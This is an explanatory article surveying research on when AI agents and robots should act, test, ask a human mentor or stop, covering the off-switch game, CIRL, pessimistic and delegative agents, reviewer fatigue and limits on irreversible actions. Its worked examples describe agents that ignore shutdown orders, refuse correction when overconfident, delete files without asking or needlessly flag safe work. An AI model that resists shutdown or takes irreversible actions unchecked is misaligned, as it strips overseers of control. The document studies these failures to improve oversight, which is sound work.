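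To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and it samples a world where nobody needs the folder and a mentor who would delete it, for a value of 0.8. The difference is 0.2, so if the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. It also defers whenever every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

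Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove a safety result, summarised as "pessimists respect precedent". For any event that has never happened, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it if β is high enough, even if the designers never thought of it.

The proof uses a copy of the true world model in which all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the truth, so no data can count against it. With β high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent plans for, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

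(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the copy's prior divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the chance of failure below 5%.

An agent this cautious treats harmless novelties like disasters, because the theorem applies equally to both. Cohen and Hutter give no time limits for their results, and the agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models.

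### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, provided that the mentor never takes an action that leads to a trap and, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor's habits. It regularly picks one at random according to its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent defers to the mentor. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't keep asking for help forever because of unlikely ones.

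Suppose one hypothesis predicts that an administrator sometimes deletes folders of a certain kind, and another predicts that the administrator never does. While both are on the list, the agent leaves such folders to the administrator. Once the administrator deletes one, the second hypothesis is shown to be false, and the agent may delete such folders without asking.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead. If the planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on the average loss falls to a tenth, while the number of times the agent defers grows about tenfold. But multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 makes the bound at least 1,000 times as large.

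| Method | Main assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when unfamiliar, 2024 | Advice carries over to similar situations; the mentor's policy belongs to a known, simple class | Total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
| Ask when unfamiliar, 2025 | The same, where actions also change later situations | Average reward approaches the mentor's |
| Pessimistic agent | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models; real rewards stay above a fixed positive level | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor; probably never the first to cause a given event |
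| Delegative learning | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; the mentor avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | Average reward approaches the best possible |

In all four, the share of decisions that the agent leaves to its mentor approaches zero.

### Robots that ask

In practice, robots use simpler rules. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system in which a language model proposes up to four next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a confidence score. The robot discards options that score below a threshold set by conformal prediction on 400 example scenarios. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

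When a robot is asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should keep both options and ask which is meant. If its language model were wrongly confident that the metal bowl was meant, the robot would microwave it without asking and could start a fire. Calibration limits how often the right option is missing from the ones the robot keeps, but it doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be.

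| Real-robot task | Target | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It holds if the robot can carry out the plan, new scenarios resemble the calibration ones, and the person answers faithfully.

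*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a way for the robot to recognise tasks it can't do. A world model imagines the results of ten possible action sequences, and a vision-language model describes each result in words. A second model scores the descriptions, along with "none of the above". If only one description passes the conformal threshold, the robot acts. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from the correction.

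The researchers measured how much of each run needed human help:

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | Person decides when to step in | Robot asks when an ensemble disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Part of the advantage comes from counting each question as a single step of help. The ensemble also asked for help when its networks produced different movements, even though more than one may work. The method's guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will land in the bin, nothing prompts the robot to ask for help.

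Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help by counting failures of whole tasks. Their robot policy predicts how far its action will be from an expert's and asks for help when that distance exceeds the threshold. The researchers test candidate thresholds on a set of calibration tasks and keep those with so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation. They then use the one that makes the policy ask least often. Across four sets of benchmark tasks, this raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of policy without help.

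This approach is hard to use when a failure does permanent harm. Suppose there are 20 candidate thresholds and the designers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%. With 100 calibration tasks, a threshold passes if it leads to no more than two failures. If the limit is 0.1% instead, even a threshold that never leads to a failure needs about 6,000 tasks to pass.

### How often software agents ask

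According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic gives the figures as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. These figures don't measure whether the agent asks the right questions.

Researchers test this with tasks that leave out something important. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to ask this, and CodeLlama-70B assumed the user wanted the list sorted by ascending ID.

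Benchmarks differ in how strictly they score an agent's questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* records whether the agent asked for clarification at any point in an underspecified task, so a question about the wrong detail could count as a success. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five obstacles in each task, and the agent must ask a specific question about each one. Unnecessary questions lower the score. Training agents on this score improved their questions and raised the share of tasks they completed.

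Current models still miss most of the key questions. When *CONTRA* (2026) simply prompted GPT-5.5 to ask questions, 59% of those it asked were key, but it found only 15% of all the key questions. With the paper's own method, which searches for questions whose answers would change what the program does, GPT-5.5 found 37% of the key questions, and 50% of those it asked were key. An older method also found 37% with the smaller GPT-5-mini, but only 14% of the questions it asked were key.

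These tests mostly concern what the user wants. If an agent guesses the wrong sort order, someone can fix it by changing a line of code. An agent that asks good questions about requirements might still not ask before deleting a home directory, because it may see nothing ambiguous about the command.

### Mentors who are wrong, tired or late

Asking is worthwhile only if the mentor's answer is likely to be better than the agent's own choice. In the reject-option example, acting without help carries a 2% chance of losing $1,000, and asking costs $2. Asking is therefore worth the $2 only if the chance of losing the files after the mentor's answer is below 1.8%. The off-switch game, which models when an agent gains by letting a person overrule it, depends on a similar comparison.

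A single mistake by a mentor can also lead the agent to make many. If the administrator deletes a needed folder by accident, Kosoy's agent concludes that deleting such folders is safe and may delete others. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only events that have never happened, so it no longer protects against an event once the mentor has caused it.

Plaut and colleagues assume in both papers that the mentor's policy is fixed, but people pay less attention when they get too many questions. Suppose an agent with a strict threshold asks 200 questions a day, which cover 95% of its dangerous actions, and the tired mentor notices the danger in 60% of those. Together they stop 57% of the dangerous actions. If a looser threshold means 20 questions a day, which cover 80% of the dangerous actions, and the mentor notices the danger in 95% of those, they stop 76%.

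Users do stop checking every step. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, Anthropic's data show that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they may have changed strategy rather than grown tired of checking. The Decoder reports that some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' tool calls on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

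The theorems also assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. Suppose an agent is driving a car at 10 m/s on a slippery road and needs 25 m to stop. If the operator takes three seconds to reply, the car travels 30 m in that time, so the agent must ask at least 55 m before the obstacle. A software agent can usually wait, though a user who is asleep may not answer for hours.

### Situations that only look familiar

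An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations won't ask about a danger it can't distinguish from a safe case. The delete command has the same text whether or not the variable is set. If the agent represents the situation only by that text, the distance between the two cases is zero. Local generalization then requires the same advice to be equally safe in both cases. It isn't, so none of Plaut and colleagues' guarantees apply.

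In one medical example, the risk of cancer rises sharply for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are therefore not really similar, and a good representation has to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that representation in full, but its measure of distance has to reflect it. When the simulated car was on a slippery patch, its speed and steering both looked normal, so an agent using a distance based on them would not have asked for help.

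Even if the agent asks, the mentor may not see the danger. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An administrator might approve a request to "clear the old build files" without knowing that the variable is unset. If the agent instead asks the administrator to write the command, they may use the version that stops with an error when the variable is empty.

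## Choosing between acting, testing, asking and stopping

Testing, asking and stopping early all have drawbacks, which an agent has to weigh against the harm each might prevent. For testing and asking, the comparison depends on the value of information, meaning how much better the agent expects to do if it decides after getting the answer rather than before. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) developed the idea, and *Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user a question.

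### What an answer is worth

Suppose the car in the braking example is still far enough from the obstacle to stop on any road, and gives poor grip a 10% probability. A crash costs 1,000, stopping 5, a brake test 1 and asking a remote operator 3. The test always gives the right answer. The operator always recognises good grip but misses 1% of dangerous cases. If the car learns that the grip is poor, it stops. The expected costs are:

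- Going on: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- Stopping: 5
- Testing: 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5
- Asking: 3 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000), or about 4.5

In general,

value of information = min over a of E[cost of a] − E[min over a of E[cost of a | answer]]

where a ranges over the actions open to the agent. Without more information, the car's best choice is to stop, at a cost of 5. With a free test, its expected cost would be 0.5, so the test result is worth 4.5 and the car should pay 1 for it. The operator's answer is worth about 3.5 and costs 3, so asking is only slightly better than stopping. If the test itself carries a 1% chance of a crash, its expected cost rises to 11.5 and asking becomes the best choice.

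An answer is useful only if it could change the decision. If the car put the probability of poor grip at 50%, an all-clear from the operator would still leave a 1% chance of it. The average loss from going on would then be about 10, so the car should stop whatever the operator says.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule by which some agents ask a question when they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty enough to justify asking. But an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) therefore scores an agent's questions by how much the missing fact could change the best plan. The benchmark uses a solver that knows the true facts, while a working agent would have to rely on its own beliefs.

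The chance of failure is not enough to decide when to ask for help, because help may make no difference. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed language-model agents to the same point in simulated household tasks, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. Improving the failure score's calibration didn't help, because it left the order of the cases unchanged. Training the same kind of predictor on the results of handing over, instead of on failure, cut the average loss relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

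One controller was trained on the results of trying every option from the same state. On 300 new tasks, it handed 35% to a stronger model and succeeded at 45%. A controller that handed over tasks when failure was predicted handed over 48% and succeeded at 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Developers can try every option from the same state in a simulator, but not with real crashes.

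### How overconfidence suppresses both testing and asking

The car calculates all these costs from its own estimate of the danger.

| Probability given to poor grip | Go on | Test | Ask | Stop | Apparent best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.005 | 3.0 | 5 | go on |
| 10% | 100 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | test |
| 90% | 900 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 5 | stop |

If the car's model wrongly assigns poor grip a probability of 0.1%, the car drives on without testing or asking. It calculates an expected loss of 1.0, but if the real probability is 10%, the expected loss is 100. The arithmetic is correct, so repeating it more carefully would give the same result.

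This circularity affects any agent that decides in this way. Information can't be worth more than the loss it might prevent, and the agent estimates that loss with the same model the information would correct. The more confidently the model underestimates the danger, the less effort the agent will put into checking.

A free test would avoid the problem in this example. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent's expected result worse. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally refuse even free information, because it might mislead them. Some forms of pessimism could therefore discourage an agent from asking.

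Even a well-calibrated probability does not ensure a sensible decision. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave language-model agents fabricated but relevant-looking evidence about outcomes that nobody could know. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48, so an audit of the probabilities alone would have missed the change in decisions.

### The off-switch game

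*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of information to explain why an agent might let a person overrule it. The robot in the paper is unsure about what the person wants, rather than about its surroundings. It is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. U may be negative, and only the person knows its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

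A rational person allows the action only when U is at least zero. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot's gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the person will use it only when switching off is better.

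Neth repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators. An assistant thinks the value of booking an expensive hotel is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the person approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident that booking is good and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

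With a gain that small, an occasional wrong answer is enough to make asking look worse. Neth calculates that the confident assistant does better by its own estimate if it books without asking, once the person's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found the general pattern. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

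Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's preferred choice. As σ shrinks, the first term disappears, leaving only the loss from mistaken corrections. Refusing correction is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot refuses for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents will be difficult to correct and underconfident ones ineffective.

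### When the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from orders and then do what seems best. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a robot whose model doesn't include whether the road is wet may treat an order to slow down on a wet road as a mistake. Adding irrelevant terms to the model made the robots more obedient, so the paper recommends including too many terms rather than too few.

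Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework for agents that learn a person's goals while helping them.) In one example, a safe action earns 1, while a risky action either earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability. The person knows which outcome the risky action would have, but the agent doesn't. There is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a wrong sign, so that it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty agent always takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. Faulty agents therefore cause the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5 and makes it negative whatever orders the person gives.

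The person can achieve an expected result of 0.9 if the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders. This protection fails if the agent can avoid the states in which the order works. Even so, Carey argues that safety should depend on something like one small, verified shutdown module, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs and goals being right.

Even when an agent's model is correct and the person is perfectly rational, the agent can have good reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. The agent knows which version of the operating system the code works with, and the person knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations of what the code needs and what the computer runs are equally likely.

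| Computer | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the person's best rule is to approve only on the new version, for an average of 1. If it runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The agent could also tell the person which code it has and let the person make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or the agent less, sometimes make the best agent defer less often.

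### Later answers

Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that an agent should stop asking once it knows what people want. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the related point that nobody wants a household robot that asks before picking up each mug. It favours an agent that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated. An overconfident model does not meet that condition. For example, an assistant that is certain its owner loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, an agent has a reason to keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty.

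Another approach gives deference priority over the agent's other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate scores for deferring, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing its task. The scores have strict priorities, so a high estimate of the task's value can't outweigh deference. The paper also bounds the chance of a safety violation when the agent has learned each score imperfectly, but designers still need to know how large the errors in the learned scores are.

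In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that learns over many rounds when to ask and an overseer who learns when to check. They prove that if the agent gains by asking less, the overseer is no worse off, provided that the two players' rewards are linked in a particular way and asking is a burden for the agent. They suggest that designers set the rewards to meet these conditions. But the overseer can't intervene when the agent chooses not to ask, so an agent that misjudges the danger can still act alone.

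### Rules that override the agent's estimate

Designers can instead require the agent to test, ask or stop in certain conditions, regardless of its own estimate of the danger. In the table, the car always estimates a 0.1% chance of poor grip, and the columns show the expected loss if that estimate is right and if it is wrong. The warning signal is hypothetical and goes off on 90% of slippery roads and 20% of good ones.

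| Rule | Real chance 0.1% | Real chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the car's estimate and go on | 1.0 | 100 |
| Stop if the warning goes off | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Always test | 1.005 | 1.5 |
| Always ask | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Always stop | 5 | 5 |

Compared with going on, always testing adds only 0.005 to the loss if the car's estimate is right, and reduces the loss by 98.5 if the estimate is wrong. Few real tests are this safe and reliable, but the comparison shows why a fixed rule can be worth having even when the agent sees no need for it. False alarms can also be acceptable if each does little harm. When the real chance of poor grip is 0.1%, more than 99% of the warnings are false, but the rule adds only about 0.1 to the average loss.

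### Observed prediction errors

A trigger can use the agent's observed errors instead of its confidence. Robot filters that compare predicted and observed states do this, and Milli and colleagues propose a version for models of people. Their robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to choose the ordered action. With the right model, they nearly always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when the model was incomplete and made no difference after the first ten orders when it was complete.

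As with the robot filters, this helps only if errors show up before the dangerous action, and the car's errors appear only when it brakes. Harmless surprises, such as a gust of wind, cause false alarms. Milli and colleagues' robot must also follow any poor orders it receives during the trial period, even if its model is right.

### Distance from past advice

An agent that asks for help whenever it has no advice from a similar situation doesn't rely on its estimate of the danger, so wrongly estimating the risk at 0.1% wouldn't stop it from asking. But it still won't ask if its measure of similarity wrongly matches a dangerous situation to one it has advice about, and a measure learned from the same data as the world model may miss the same hazards.

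False alarms are most common early on, when almost everything is new. They also increase with the number of features the agent considers. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and the agent may have to ask about each one it meets. Ignoring some features reduces the questions, but the agent might then miss one that affects safety, such as ice on the road.

### Limits on irreversible actions

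A rule can also depend on whether an action is reversible rather than on how likely it is to cause harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions this way before a task begins, based on the agent's tools. *POLAR* (2026) gives the highest score to actions with an exact inverse, a lower score to those that a later action can only partly make up for, and zero to those with external side effects. A comparison system in *POLAR* instead asks a language model whether each action is reversible, so the trigger again depends on a model's prediction.

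*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users had falsely accused of making mistakes. The agents often "corrected" work that was already right. The paper tested a gate that held back deletions and similar commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate cut the over-correction rate by about 72%, but the agents still often confessed to mistakes they hadn't made.

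The limit assumes that designers can recognise every irreversible action. That is hard when a tool can run any program, since an ordinary-looking script may contain the delete command. The limit also raises false alarms for permanent but harmless actions, such as sending a routine email or deleting files that really are old. *Parallax* (2026) reduces these false alarms by saving a copy before each destructive action, so that local deletions can be undone. A sent email can't be undone this way, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

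For the car, the irreversible step is passing the 25 m point, the last point from which it could stop on the slippery road. A rule could require the car to test its brakes or ask before passing this point. The rule wouldn't use the 0.1% estimate, but it would assume that no road is more slippery than the one used to set the 25 m point.

### Mandatory review

If a person must approve every action, the agent doesn't have to judge when to ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says approving every action is impossible for agents that carry out long chains of actions. It recommends review at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

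Mandatory review depends on the reviewer being able to see the danger and still looking for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't show what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

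Most reviews are false alarms, because most actions are safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a language-model guard on 125 mostly difficult coding actions. The guard caught every dangerous action only when it also sent nearly every safe one for review. Turan also simulated a reviewer whose attention starts to fade after 25 reviews. With this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent everything for review, and 42% got through when it sent 64% of actions. The test set was small and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the figures show how sending more actions for review could let more dangerous ones through, but not how large the effect is.

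Confining an agent to a sandbox can remove many of the false alarms, but only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Designers can also test the reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving them harmless-looking proposals that contain serious errors, and blocking the actions before they take effect. If reviewers approve these proposals, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy allows.

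### When to test, ask or stop

Testing is best when the test is quick, its result could change the decision, and the agent would still have a safe option after a bad result. With a 10% chance of poor grip, the car should test rather than ask if the test has less than about a 0.3% chance of causing a crash. Designers should estimate the test's crash risk for the worst plausible road, because the agent's own estimate may be wrong.

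Asking is better when the agent can't test safely and the mentor knows something the agent doesn't. If little is lost by stopping, the mentor must also be very reliable. In the same example, asking beats stopping only if the operator misses fewer than 1.5% of dangerous cases. The answer must also arrive while the agent can still use it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that waiting may show whether the agent needs help but risks an irreversible action in the meantime.

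If the agent has no safe test and no reliable mentor who can answer in time, it should stop, provided that stopping is safe. With the operator who misses 1% of dangerous cases, stopping is also better than asking once the chance of poor grip exceeds about 13%. Some agents can't always stop safely. A drone whose route crosses a crowd, for example, has to decide whether to go ahead before it takes off, or while it can still turn back.
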